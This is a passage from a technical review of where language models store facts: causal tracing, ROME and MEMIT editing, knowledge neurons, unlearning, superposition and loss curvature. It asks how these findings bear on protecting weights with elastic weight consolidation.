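ROME edits one fact at a time. Its successor MEMIT, which the same group described in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), inserts many facts at once by spreading the changes over several MLP layers. For each fact, it calculates how the state at the last layer of the chosen range must change, then edits the layers in turn so that each supplies a roughly equal share of that change. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) gives the update for one layer as (M − WK)Kᵀ(C + KKᵀ)⁻¹, where K now holds the new keys, M their target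 values and C the covariance of the old keys. This replaces ROME's exact constraint with a compromise between old and new pairs. In GPT-J the range is layers 3 to 8, and *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024) reports that 10,000 edits took about nine hours.

### Why a trace is not an importance score

Causal tracing scores a model's internal states, whereas EWC has to protect individual weights. A traced window of ten MLP layers in GPT-2 XL contains about 205 million weights, or 13 per cent of the model. A developer could use the trace to protect the whole window, but this would penalise changes to all those weights equally and hinder new learning just as other uniform penalties do.

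Meng and colleagues first tried restoring the output of one MLP or attention layer at a time, but the effects were generally negligible, so they restored a window of layers instead. They concluded that the model accumulates the decisive information across layers.

Restoring a layer's output also doesn't measure how much damage to that layer would harm the answer. If an answer requires the outputs of two layers together, restoring either output alone does nothing, so tracing gives both layers a score of zero, even though damage to either would destroy the answer. If either output is enough by itself, tracing gives both layers a high score, even though the model could lose one of them without harm.

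EWC relies on gradients, which may identify different locations than causal tracing does. Meng and colleagues compared their traces with integrated gradients, a method that scores each state by how the output responds as the state changes gradually. The integrated-gradient maps were scattered and showed neither the importance of the last subject token nor the role of the middle MLP layers. By contrast, *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found that multiplying each activation by its gradient identified the same early site as tracing. Both comparisons concern states, so whether individual weights in the traced layers would have high Fisher values remains open.

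### How the settings change the picture

The result of a trace also depends on experimental choices unrelated to the model. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) varied how to corrupt the prompt, how many layers to restore together, and how to measure the recovery. "Activation patching" is a broader name for methods, including causal tracing, that copy states from one run to another.

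Instead of adding noise, an experimenter can replace the subject with a similar one, such as "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum". Zhang and Nanda built 145 pairs of such prompts and restored five MLP layers at a time in GPT-2 XL. Noise produced a clear peak around layer 16, but the peak was barely visible with replacement. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with replacement.

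One explanation is that noise pushes the model into states it never encounters on real text. Zhang and Nanda examined this in a smaller model, GPT-2 small, on prompts such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". Certain attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer, complete this sentence by copying "Mary". They normally give the right name 58 per cent of their attention. When Zhang and Nanda swapped the names, the heads worked as before and copied the other name. When they added noise instead, the heads gave 26 per cent of their attention to the right name and 21 per cent to the wrong one. The noise had disrupted the copying mechanism as well as removing information.

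The two corruptions also remove different information. After replacement, the subject is still a famous European landmark, so restoration can reveal only the states that distinguish the Eiffel Tower from the Colosseum. Noise removes the information the two landmarks share as well, so its high peak may partly reflect general processing of landmarks, which is common to many facts. On addition and subtraction in GPT-J, however, Zhang and Nanda found that replacement produced the sharper peak, by a factor of up to four.

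To test the window size, they restored one MLP layer at a time and added up the effects of neighbouring layers. Restoring windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers together gave peaks 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as these sums. When they restored single layers, the middle peak was weak or absent.

Part of such a gap can come from measuring probabilities rather than logits. Suppose an answer's logit is −4 after noise, and restoring either of two layers raises it by 2. Restoring one layer raises the probability from 0.02 to 0.12, a gain of 0.10, while restoring both raises it to 0.50, a gain of 0.48. The joint gain is more than twice the sum of the separate gains, even though the layers' effects on the logit are additive. Zhang and Nanda suggest that the gap may also arise because restoring a window blocks corrupted information from entering between its layers, or because the layers together perform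 a step that none can perform alone.

Which token seems to matter also depends on the measure. The table gives the ratio of the total MLP effect at the last subject token to the total at the middle subject tokens, for windows of five layers.

| Corruption | Measured by probability | Measured by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

The logit difference compares the score of the right answer with that of a specific wrong one. When noise was used with this measure, the middle tokens mattered more than the last one. Zhang and Nanda recommend using token replacement and logit differences where possible, and windows of layers only when single layers show little effect.

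Meng and colleagues had tested other kinds of noise and found similar traces, but replacing the subject is a larger change. The choice of settings affects how sharply facts appear to concentrate in the middle MLP layers, and this part of the claim would matter most for deciding which parameters to protect.

### How attention extracts the answer

The weights that turn information about the subject into a specific answer lie outside the early site. In a 2023 study of GPT-2 and GPT-J, Geva and colleagues examined this step by converting the models' internal vectors into lists of the tokens they make more likely.

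By the upper layers of GPT-2, nearly half of the 50 tokens that the subject's vector most favoured were related to the subject. For the footballer Joe Montana, GPT-J's list included "NFL" and "quarterback". Cancelling ten early MLP layers at the subject's last token reduced the share of related tokens by about 88 per cent, while cancelling attention there reduced it by less than 30 per cent. This supports the importance of MLP layers in recall, but locates much of their contribution below the middle layers that Meng and colleagues emphasised.

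The correct answer usually ranked far from the top of the list. When attention later extracted it, its average rank in the subject's vector was about 1,000. Geva and colleagues counted an extraction whenever the top-ranked token in a layer's update at the end of the prompt matched the model's final answer. By that measure, MLP layers in GPT-2 extracted the answer for 31.3 per cent of the prompts, less than half the share for attention.

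Attention weights may themselves store some facts. For 30.2 per cent of extractions in GPT-2 and 39.3 per cent in GPT-J, Geva and colleagues found an attention head whose weights directly linked a subject token to the answer. In GPT-2 these links were spread over 150 heads, mostly in layers 24 to 45, and the most frequently used heads each encoded hundreds of links.

EWC should be able to identify heads that serve so many facts. But training on new facts would use the same heads, so protecting them strongly could make new facts harder to learn.

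### Tests on newer models

The two main sites appear in many later models. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) traced facts about cities in Llama-3.1-70B, Gemma-2-27b, Mixtral-8x22B and Aya-23-35B. Each model had one site in the middle layers at the subject and another later in the network, and the layers were similar across prompt languages. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) repeated the original procedure on Gemma-2-2B and chose layers 3 to 10 for editing, because freezing MLP layers there had a much larger effect than freezing attention.

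The pattern extends beyond models that generate text from left to right. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* traced four models that fill in masked tokens using the text on both sides, including LLaDA and Dream. All four had an early site driven mainly by MLP layers and a late site driven mainly by attention. As in GPT-2 XL, restoring a single layer had little effect.

The role of attention at the early site varies most between models. The same study found an additional contribution from early attention in Qwen and in Dream, whose training started from Qwen's weights. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found a stronger effect in Dream-7B, where restoring attention at the subject in layers 0 to 5 raised the answer's probability by about 25 percentage points, and reported a similar early effect in LLaDA. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember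 Facts the Same Way?* (2025) found that early MLP layers matter most in GPT-style models, while recall in Qwen-based models depends more on attention.

*On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025) used a different method on Llama 3.1 8B and got a less orderly result. It converted internal vectors directly into token scores and found practically no effect on the answer in the first 15 layers. The paper notes that this technique may be unreliable in larger models, so the result is weak evidence against an early site.

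*CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) describes tracing as a standard way to identify the critical layers, and the survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) calls the wider family of causal methods the "gold standard for localization". However, several of the new traces restore windows of layers, as the original did, so they confirm that the pattern recurs under similar settings but don't resolve Zhang and Nanda's doubts about how concentrated it is.

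The differences between models would matter to anyone who used a trace to choose which layers to protect. Both experiments in which EWC failed to preserve facts included Qwen models, and a penalty limited to the middle MLP layers could miss much of what those models use to recall facts. Ordinary EWC avoids this mistake because it covers both attention and MLP layers.

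## Editing a fact where tracing does not find it

Meng and colleagues found that traces and edits agreed when averaged over many facts, but averages can match even when the results for individual facts don't. Hase and colleagues compared the two measurements fact by fact and found that a trace gives almost no guidance on which layer to edit.

### The same edit at nine layers

They used GPT-J, which has 28 layers, and 652 CounterFact facts that it completed correctly. For each fact, they restored five adjacent MLP layers at a time and recorded the largest effect at any token, as a fraction of the total drop in probability. In the earlier Space Needle example, where the probability dropped by 0.922, a recovery of 0.599 would count as 0.65. Many facts had strong effects outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT edit, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

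They then used ROME to insert a false answer at layer 6, its default in GPT-J, and separately at layers 1, 5, 9, 13, 17, 21, 25 and 28. They scored each edit by how much of the possible improvement it achieved:

rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

where p is the probability of the new answer. An edit that raises "Rome" from 0.02 to 0.51 scores 0.5, and a perfect edit scores 1.

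If a fact were easiest to change where tracing finds it, the rewrite score at a layer would rise with the tracing effect there. At layer 6 the correlation was −0.13, so facts with strong traces at that layer were slightly harder to rewrite. At most other layers it was close to zero. Regressions over all the layers gave the same picture:

| Predictor | Variance in rewrite score explained (%) |
|---|---|
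| Choice of layer | 94.7 |
| Tracing effect | 1.6 |
| Both | 94.8 |

The 94.7 per cent is less informative than it looks, because ROME's average score was above 96 per cent at every layer except the last. Most of the variation is therefore probably between the last layer and all the others. Scores of 1 at eight layers and 0 at the ninth would have a standard deviation of 0.31, close to the value of about 0.32 implied by the regression errors that Hase and colleagues report. Nearly every edit succeeded, so there was little variation left for tracing to predict.

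Their other measurements leave more variance for tracing to explain, but it still explains little. When they scored edits on paraphrases of the prompt, layer alone explained 27.9 per cent of the variance, tracing alone 0.1 per cent, and both together 30.3 per cent. The result was much the same with GPT-2 XL, a second dataset, wider tracing windows, and a localisation method that sets internal states to zero instead of restoring them. It also held for the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, which should have been the easiest to locate.

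The relation may be weak partly because the traces themselves are unstable. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), which presents a tool for exploring localisation and editing, traced each fact using several wordings. Depending on the wording, the Eiffel Tower's location appeared at layer 12, 16 or 20, and the Space Needle's at layer 14 or 18. These are only a few examples, and the wordings differ slightly in meaning, but shifts of four to eight layers are large when choosing a single layer to edit or protect.

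Researchers still use average traces to choose a region for editing. *Moir* (2026), for example, picks the six adjacent layers with the largest total tracing effect in each model. The findings of Hase and colleagues don't rule this out, because early and middle layers tend to be good places to edit. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* chooses the region more directly, by trying edits at different layers and keeping the range that works best. That range overlapped with the traced site but didn't match it exactly.

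### Four other ways to change a fact

Inserting a false answer is a different task from restoring a true one, so Hase and colleagues also tried four tasks that resemble tracing more closely. Take the prompt "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in", which GPT-J completes with "Spain". The original task, Error Injection, trains the model to answer "Sweden". The variants are:

- **Tracing Reversal:** make the model give the answer it gives when noise hides the subject.
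- **Fact Erasure:** lower the probability of "Spain".
- **Fact Amplification:** raise the probability of "Spain" further.
- **Fact Forcing:** make the model answer "Spain" even when noise hides the subject.

They did each task with ROME, MEMIT and fine-tuning with limited weight changes. The table shows how much of the variance in rewrite score the choice of layer explained, and how many percentage points tracing added to that, for ROME and for fine-tuning five adjacent layers.

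| Task | Fine-tuning: layer | Fine-tuning: added by tracing | ROME: layer | ROME: added by tracing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error Injection | 77.5 | 0.2 | 94.7 | 0.1 |
| Tracing Reversal | 75.1 | 0.1 | 29.4 | 1.5 |
| Fact Erasure | 69.8 | 0.2 | 85.7 | 0.0 |
| Fact Amplification | 42.4 | 1.1 | 88.0 | 0.0 |
| Fact Forcing | 63.4 | 3.2 | 42.2 | 0.3 |

The clearest relation between tracing results and editing success appeared in Fact Forcing with fine-tuning. Like causal tracing, this task uses a noised input and aims to recover the true answer. Hase and colleagues attribute the relation to the noise, because the other tasks varied the target answer and whether to raise or lower its probability without producing the same effect. Even in Fact Forcing, tracing added only about 3 points, and editing a fixed early or middle layer for every fact worked better than using tracing to choose the layer.

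The erasure result is the most relevant to forgetting, because it concerns losing an old answer. Tracing did not identify the layers where an optimised change would most easily remove "Spain".

### Why an edit can work in another layer

Since information about a fact builds up over several layers, Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override what several earlier or later layers contribute. They summarise this as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

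A simple sum shows how this could happen. Suppose five layers contribute 0, 1, 6, 2 and 1 to the lead of "Seattle" over "Rome", for a total of 10. Tracing would pick the third layer. But an edit that makes the first layer contribute −12 changes the total to −2, and the model answers "Rome", even though the first layer contributed nothing to the original answer.

Real layers are less interchangeable than this. Hase and colleagues point out that swapping layers badly damages a transformer, because later layers depend on the right input from earlier ones. Where new information enters should therefore matter, and they leave the override explanation as a hypothesis. In their view, tracing still shows where a model carries information during a run, while editing shows where an intervention can change the answer.

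### What a successful edit shows

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, make the complementary argument that a successful edit is weak evidence about location. They studied truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads, using 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. An earlier method selected the 16 heads whose internal vectors best separated true answers from false ones, then added a fixed vector at each to make the model more truthful. When Wang and Veitch used 16 random heads instead, the method worked much less well and often had no noticeable effect, which made the selected heads look special.

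They then replaced the fixed vectors with edits trained to favour true answers, while still limiting each edit to a chosen set of heads. Random heads now often did as well as the selected ones, and both came close to training across all the heads. The earlier gap between random and selected heads had therefore depended on the crude fixed vectors. When they edited only one head, five of 24 randomly chosen heads matched training across all the heads, and none of the five had stood out in the original selection.

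Truthfulness is a broad behaviour, so the same may not hold for a single fact, but ROME's success at almost every layer of GPT-J looks similar. In both cases, a successful edit shows that a location can control an answer, but showing that the model normally uses that location requires other evidence, such as the effect of damaging it.

### When location helps to remove knowledge

Localisation may be more useful for unlearning, which aims to remove knowledge from a trained model. Suppressing an answer to one prompt isn't enough, because the model may still reveal it when asked another way.

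In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) compared two ways of choosing which weights to train. In the first, they ranked components by their effect on the final answer, using causal tracing or a faster approximation of it. In the second, they looked for the layers where the model retrieves facts about a subject. They trained simple classifiers to predict the sports of 1,567 athletes from the model's internal vectors, and chose the MLP layers where accuracy rose fastest. These were layers 2 to 7 in Gemma-7B and 2 to 8 in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B.

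They kept the number of trainable weights equal across the lookup, tracing and random selections. Each run then trained the model to forget the sport of every basketball player while keeping other facts and general language ability. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Weights trained | Forgotten facts, original prompt | Other athletes | Forgotten facts, multiple choice | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
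| Fact-lookup layers | 0.2 | 99.5 | 11.0 | 61.3 |
| Causal tracing | 20.1 | 99.8 | 84.9 | 61.1 |
| Random components | 95.2 | 98.0 | 82.2 | 61.2 |
| All MLP layers | 0.0 | 99.4 | 27.9 | 60.6 |
| All weights | 0.0 | 98.5 | 19.6 | 59.5 |

After training on the traced components, the model still answered most multiple-choice questions about the sport correctly, although it had largely stopped giving the right sport in the original format. Training the lookup layers worked far better, but it beat training all the weights by only 8.6 points. When the task was to give individual athletes a new sport, training the lookup layers beat both other methods by more than 40 points on multiple-choice questions.

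Guo and colleagues also retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the edited athletes and tested them on the other half. This recovered about 20 per cent of the lost answers after edits to the lookup layers, and up to 63 per cent after edits to the traced components. Unrestricted training and random selections were competitive with the lookup layers on this test. On CounterFact no method recovered more than 7 per cent, so the test couldn't distinguish between them.

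They answer Hase and colleagues by arguing that the kind of localisation matters. In their account, tracing tends to pick components that turn retrieved information into an answer, so training those components leaves the information available for another question format. But the lookup layers do not isolate single facts either, since the selection for 16 CounterFact facts held about 1.1 billion weights, which must serve many other facts too.

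Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) reached a more negative conclusion. Their controlled experiments in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* did not support the assumption that finding and modifying particular parameters is an effective way to remove knowledge. Such disagreements are hard to settle in ordinary models because nobody knows which weights hold a fact.

Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, avoided this problem by choosing the weights in advance. They trained models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights on the personal details of invented people, divided into six groups. Text about each group could update only its own random 5 per cent of the eligible weights, while ordinary text updated all of them. They then applied unlearning methods to three groups and checked which weights had changed. Their score is the probability that a random weight assigned to those groups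 shows more sign of unlearning than a random weight elsewhere, so a score of 0.5 is what chance would give.

For email addresses in the smaller model, the best ordinary method scored 0.515, while a method given the assigned weights scored 0.915. The higher score is expected, since that method could change only those weights. The ordinary method still suppressed the addresses nearly as well. After further training on other people's details, the method given the weights leaked the fewest addresses, but the two were equally resistant to leaking phone and driving-licence numbers. An unlearning method can therefore suppress an answer by changing weights other than those in which it was learned, much as a ROME edit can override an answer from another layer.

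### What this means for protecting weights

Suppose a developer froze the five MLP layers with the largest tracing effect for the Space Needle and trained the rest of the model on new text. ROME's results show that editing many other layers can also change the model's answer. Ordinary training isn't aimed at replacing "Seattle", but if the new text makes another answer more likely, training can change any of the unfrozen weights to produce it. The old answer could then be lost, as it was in the earlier example with two weights and a penalty on only one of them.

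EWC assigns importance differently, and a simplified model shows why the difference matters. The calculation follows from the definitions and is not a published result. Let m be the lead of "Seattle" over "Rome", and suppose each MLP layer l adds to it directly:

m = Σₗ uᵀWₗkₗ

Here kₗ is the layer's key for the Space Needle, Wₗ is its second matrix, and u is the direction that favours "Seattle" over "Rome". The contribution of layer l is uᵀWₗkₗ, which is roughly what tracing measures. The gradient of m with respect to Wₗ is ukₗᵀ, which doesn't contain Wₗ at all. If these are the only two possible answers and "Seattle" has probability p, the true Fisher values for the layer add up to

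p(1 − p) ‖u‖² ‖kₗ‖²

EWC therefore assigns the same total importance to a layer that contributes 6 to the lead and a layer that contributes nothing, if their keys have the same length. It would protect both, including the one that tracing does not find. In a real transformer, later layers also process what earlier ones add, so the Fisher values would differ, but a small tracing effect still doesn't imply a small Fisher value. The findings of Hase and colleagues are evidence against protecting only traced layers, but they do not refute EWC.

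The editing results make elastic weight consolidation's task harder, because its diagonal penalty is too small for coordinated changes, and training can spread such a change over many layers. If ten layers each contribute a tenth of the drop in the lead, the total penalty is a tenth of what it would be if one layer produced the whole drop.

### Comparing Fisher scores with forgetting

A direct test would check whether Fisher values predict which facts a model loses. An experimenter could take several thousand facts that a model completes correctly, train it on new text without a penalty, and record the change δᵢ in each weight. The diagonal Fisher then predicts the damage to fact k as

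Dₖ = ½ Σᵢ Fᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ δᵢ²

where Fᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ is the importance of weight i for fact k alone, computed at the old weights. Because the weight changes are already known, the experimenter can process one fact at a time without storing a separate list of importance values for each.

The next step is to compare Dₖ with the measured rise in loss on each fact. If the full Fisher predicted the rise and the diagonal did not, the diagonal approximation would be the problem. If both predicted it well, EWC's failures would more likely come from a poor sample of old facts or a badly chosen λ. If neither did, the weights may have moved too far for a quadratic estimate. Weighting each layer's change by its tracing effect would give a competing prediction from the same data.

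The closest evidence comes from *MixSD* (2026), which studies adding knowledge to language models by fine-tuning. It used the diagonal empirical Fisher to measure whether each update was concentrated on sensitive weights, in about 40 checkpoints for each of three model sizes. The table shows how strongly two measures correlated with the loss of earlier abilities.

| Model size | Concentration on high-Fisher weights | Total size of the weight change |
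|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| 4 billion | 0.82 | 0.02 |
| 8 billion | 0.57 | 0.10 |

These results support the idea that Fisher values identify weights that are harmful to change. But they compare whole checkpoints, so they can't show whether Fisher values distinguish a fact the model will lose from one it will keep. The checkpoints also came from different training methods, which may differ in other ways that affect forgetting.

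The test should also include the similarity between old and new subjects. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) found that a model forgets more when the internal vectors for new subjects overlap with those for old ones. For instance, after fine-tuning on new locations, "Greece" could score higher than "Italy" on a question about Milan. EWC computes its importance values before the new training begins, so they don't reflect this overlap. Dₖ includes its effect through the weight changes, but those are known only after training, too late to set the penalty.

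## Looking for single facts in neurons and in directions of weight space

Knowing which layer stores a fact does little to identify the weights to protect, because one MLP matrix in GPT-2 XL holds about 10 million weights. Some researchers have therefore looked for facts in single neurons, the units of an MLP layer that each pair one key with one value. Others have looked in directions of weight space, each of which specifies a change to many weights at once in fixed proportions.

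### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, reported that a handful of neurons express each fact in BERT. The version they used has 12 layers with 3,072 MLP neurons each, or 36,864 in all. They gave it prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is" followed by a blank, and scored every neuron at the position of the blank using integrated gradients. The method raises a neuron's activation from zero to its normal value a and adds up the slope of the answer's probability along the way:

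attribution = a ∫₀¹ P′(αa) dα

P(x) is the probability of the right answer when the neuron's activation is x, and P′ is its slope. Since only this one neuron changes, the integral equals P(a) − P(0), which is how much the probability falls when the neuron is switched off. If "Dublin" has a probability of 0.80 normally and 0.65 with the neuron at zero, the attribution is 0.15.

A neuron can score highly because of a prompt's wording rather than the fact. To filter out such neurons, Dai and colleagues used 27,738 facts with about nine wordings each. For each wording, they kept the neurons that scored at least 20 per cent of the highest score. They then discarded any that did not recur in a set percentage of the wordings, starting at 70 per cent and adjusting it in steps of five points until the average number of neurons per fact lay between two and five. The final average of 4.13 is therefore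 partly a result of how they set the filter, and it doesn't show that the other neurons are irrelevant.

The neurons were fairly specific. Two facts with the same relation shared an average of 1.23 neurons, compared with 0.09 for two facts with different relations. Setting a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 29 per cent, and doubling their activations raised it by 31 per cent. These changes are relative, so a 29 per cent fall would lower a probability of 0.80 to 0.57, and the answer would still be the model's first choice. The zeroing test also partly repeats the way the neurons were selected, because a high attribution already means that switching a neuron off lowers the probability. In a more independent test on web pages, the neurons' average activation was 0.485 on texts containing both the subject and the object, and close to zero on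 texts chosen only for containing the subject.

Dai and colleagues also tried to change facts by rewriting the values of these neurons. The new answer became the top prediction for 34.4 per cent of the facts, compared with none when they rewrote random neurons. The old answer remained the top prediction for just over half of the facts, even though the rewritten neurons were supposed to express them.

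Attribution and EWC's importance can differ for the same neuron, because attribution measures the effect of a large change and the Fisher information measures the effect of a small one. Suppose there are two possible answers, and the right one's logit exceeds the other's by 6x, where x is the neuron's activation and is normally 1. Switching the neuron off lowers the right answer's probability from 0.998 to 0.5, an attribution of 0.498. But at x = 1 the slope of the probability is only 0.015, because the model is already nearly certain. A gradient computed at the trained weights would be small for this neuron, for the same reason that EWC's penalty is too low for confident answers.

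### The same search applied to grammar

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, ran the same search on grammar instead of facts, testing the agreement between words such as "this" or "those" and the noun that follows. In BERT they found one neuron for singular words and one for plural words. The search picked out the plural neuron for every combination of a noun with "these" or "those", and the singular neuron for 93 per cent of the combinations with "this". Grammatical number was about as localised as the facts were, and its neurons lay in the same upper layers as theirs.

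Zeroing the plural neuron made plural words less likely in general, including words like "several" that the search had not used. It also lowered the probability of "scattered", which occurs more often with plural nouns but can go with a singular one, as in "scattered rioting". Niu and colleagues take this as a sign that the neurons reflect which words tend to occur together rather than a rule of grammar.

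Zeroing the neurons rarely changed the model's choice. On four tests of grammatical agreement, BERT chose the correct form in 97 to 100 per cent of cases before zeroing and 94 to 97 per cent afterwards. For facts, an earlier evaluation found that edits to knowledge neurons succeeded in 1.7 to 47.9 per cent of cases, depending on the model and the dataset.

They then tested ROME more strictly. After an edit that made Rome the capital of Canada, GPT-2 XL still completed "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada", which fits the one-way behaviour that Meng and colleagues had noticed. Edits also did not always carry over to synonyms. A model edited to recommend a lawyer for a toothache still recommended a dentist for tooth pain. In GPT-2 XL and Llama 2, between 96 and 100 per cent of edits worked on the original prompt, but scores for reversed statements and synonyms were much lower.

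Niu and colleagues conclude that MLP neurons store patterns of word use that don't qualify as knowledge. Using EWC doesn't require settling whether they do, since new training can destroy these patterns too. Their finding that the edits rarely change the model's answer matters more here. If an answer survives the loss of its knowledge neurons, it also depends on other weights, so protecting only those neurons would fail for the same reason as protecting only traced layers.

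Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) found in *Summing Up The Facts* that models recall a fact, such as which country the Colosseum is in, by adding up the contributions of several distinct mechanisms that all favour the right answer. Removing one mechanism reduces the right answer's lead over the alternatives, but the model may still answer correctly.

### Do the neurons store anything?

*Darkness Visible* (2026) argues that knowledge neurons route information that attention has already supplied. It repeated the attribution method on 20 prompts in one layer of 3,072 neurons. Eight neurons each ranked in the top 20 for at least 16 of the prompts, though the prompts had different answers, such as "Paris" and "Jupiter". Zeroing each prompt's top 20 neurons raised the probability of the right answer by 8.0 percentage points on average.

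That is the opposite of what Dai and colleagues found, and hard to reconcile with the definition of attribution, under which zeroing any one of the selected neurons should lower the probability. Either the 20 neurons interact strongly or the two implementations differ. Twenty prompts in one layer are also weak evidence for a general claim. But the paper's distinction between influence and storage is useful, because a neuron can affect an answer without storing the fact. The distinction matters little for EWC, which has to protect any weight whose change would spoil the answer.

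*Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) reports a contrary result. It looked for neurons that respond to one person or thing however the prompt describes it, and found them for many subjects in the early layers of Qwen2.5. Multiplying one such neuron's activation by a negative number made the model much worse at recalling facts about that subject, but the model still wrote fluently and its answers about other subjects barely changed. Adding the neuron's signal at a placeholder token could restore access to the facts.

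This is the best evidence for locating factual recall in single neurons, though it locates a subject rather than a single fact. One neuron seems to give access to many facts about the same person. Reversing a neuron's signal is also a stronger intervention than removing it, and as with ROME, changing an answer by intervening in one place doesn't show that the model normally depends on that place. If the model does depend on the neuron, EWC would have a clear target, but only on prompts about that person, because the weights feeding the neuron would have large gradients on those prompts and small ones everywhere else.

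### Superposition

A rough count suggests that facts must share neurons. If each of the 27,738 facts in the BERT study has 4.13 neurons, an average neuron serves about three facts, and BERT also needs its neurons for everything else it does. Researchers call the general phenomenon superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons or dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), which studied it in very small networks, notes that neurons in the first MLP layer of language models often respond to many unrelated things.

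Two neurons can hold three features in this way, if the features point in directions 120 degrees apart:

f₁ = (1, 0), f₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), f₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

To read off a feature, the next layer multiplies each of the two activations by the matching component of that feature's direction, adds the products, and sets any negative sum to zero. When only f₁ is present, the sums for the three features are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so the layer detects only f₁. When f₂ and f₃ are present together, the activations add up to (−1, 0), and f₂ and f₃ each read 0.5 instead of 1. The scheme works well when features rarely occur together. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep learning theory, therefore describes rare features as natural candidates for superposition.

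Facts can share neurons with little interference when a model never needs them at the same token, as with Michael Jordan's sport and Babe Ruth's sport. In *Fact Finding*, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) guess that a model such as GPT-3 knows more facts than it has neurons. They chose factual recall to test whether anyone could work out, neuron by neuron, how a network computes with features in superposition.

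"Fact Finding: Attempting to Reverse-Engineer Factual Recall on the Neuron Level" examines how the language model Pythia 2.8B recalls which of three sports each of about 1,500 athletes plays. The lookup happens in MLP layers 2 to 6, at the last token of the athlete's name. These layers turn the name into a vector from which the sport can be read with a simple linear measurement. Geva and colleagues had traced a similar route in GPT-2 and GPT-J.

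Nanda and colleagues could not assign the lookup to particular neurons or to a single layer. They ruled out the simplest hypothesis, that certain neurons detect a full name, such as "Michael" followed by "Jordan", and directly output everything known about that person. Their best guess was that some layers first scramble the name into a distinctive code, which later layers use to look up the sport, but the evidence was mixed and the strong form of this idea was also false. They also found that the five layers were not doing the same job in parallel, since breaking the connections between them disrupted the recall.

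Nanda and colleagues suspect there is little more structure to find, because a table of arbitrary pairs lacks the meaningful intermediate steps that a network can use when it generalises. Small networks they trained to memorise arbitrary labels for pairs of numbers were no easier to interpret. Nanda later called the project's results fairly negative. The study covered one kind of fact in one model, so other facts may be stored in a more orderly way.

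Superposition is a problem for EWC even though EWC doesn't need to interpret neurons. If thousands of facts each use a different mixture of the same weights, those weights will tend to have similar average importance, and so similar Fisher values. EWC would then restrain them all about equally and lose the advantage over an even penalty that it showed in LoRA fine-tuning.

### Sharp for one item, flat on average

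Directions of weight space are a more natural unit than neurons for overlapping facts, because a fact spread over thousands of weights may still depend on a single direction. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) looked for such directions in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*. They relied on earlier findings that the loss on a memorised item tends to have sharp curvature. Small changes to certain weights can ruin the answer, because the model has no general rule to fall back on.

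Averaging the curvature over many items hides this. Take 1,000 memorised items, and suppose the loss on item i has curvature c in a private direction uᵢ that no other item uses. Suppose all the items also depend on one shared direction s, again with curvature c. If these directions are at right angles, the average curvature is

F = (c/1000) Σᵢ uᵢuᵢᵀ + c ssᵀ

Averaging leaves each private direction with a thousandth of its curvature, while the shared direction keeps all of it. A step in either direction would harm a given item equally, but the average makes the private one look a thousand times safer. Strictly speaking, the private directions are diluted, since none of the curvatures here is negative, though Merullo and colleagues write that they largely cancel out in the average.

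Memorisation is usually associated with high curvature, because curvature measured on one item is high where the model has memorised it. But curvature averaged over a large dataset is high where many items share a mechanism, so memorised material should sit mostly in directions where this average is low.

### Removing the flat directions

To test this, Merullo and colleagues took the MLP matrices of OLMo-2 7B, a language model whose training data are public, and estimated their curvature with K-FAC on about 20 million tokens. Let uᵢ now be an eigenvector of K-FAC's output-gradient matrix G with eigenvalue λᵢ, and vⱼ an eigenvector of its input matrix A with eigenvalue μⱼ. Together they define a direction for the whole weight matrix W, with estimated curvature λᵢμⱼ. The matrix is a sum over all such pairs:

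W = Σᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ uᵢvⱼᵀ, where Cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀWvⱼ

They sorted the pairs by curvature, kept those with the highest curvature until they had 60 per cent of the total curvature, and set the rest to zero. For example, if G has eigenvalues 9 and 1 and A has eigenvalues 4 and 1, the four pairs have curvatures of 36, 9, 4 and 1. The first exceeds 60 per cent of the total of 50, so the edit would remove the other three components of the matrix.

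This edit changed two of the three MLP matrices in each of layers 23, 24 and 25 of the 32-layer model. The comparison was BalancedSubnet, an unlearning method that takes a list of memorised passages and switches off individual weights until the model stops reciting them. Both edits made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text, by about the same amount. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

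| Test | Original model | Flat directions removed | BalancedSubnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciting passages from the training data | 99.9 | 3.4 | 6.0 |
| Reciting historical quotations | 99.9 | 16.1 | 60.0 |
| TriviaQA (facts from memory) | 78.0 | 64.8 | 76.6 |
| PopQA (facts from memory) | 80.7 | 59.8 | 77.9 |
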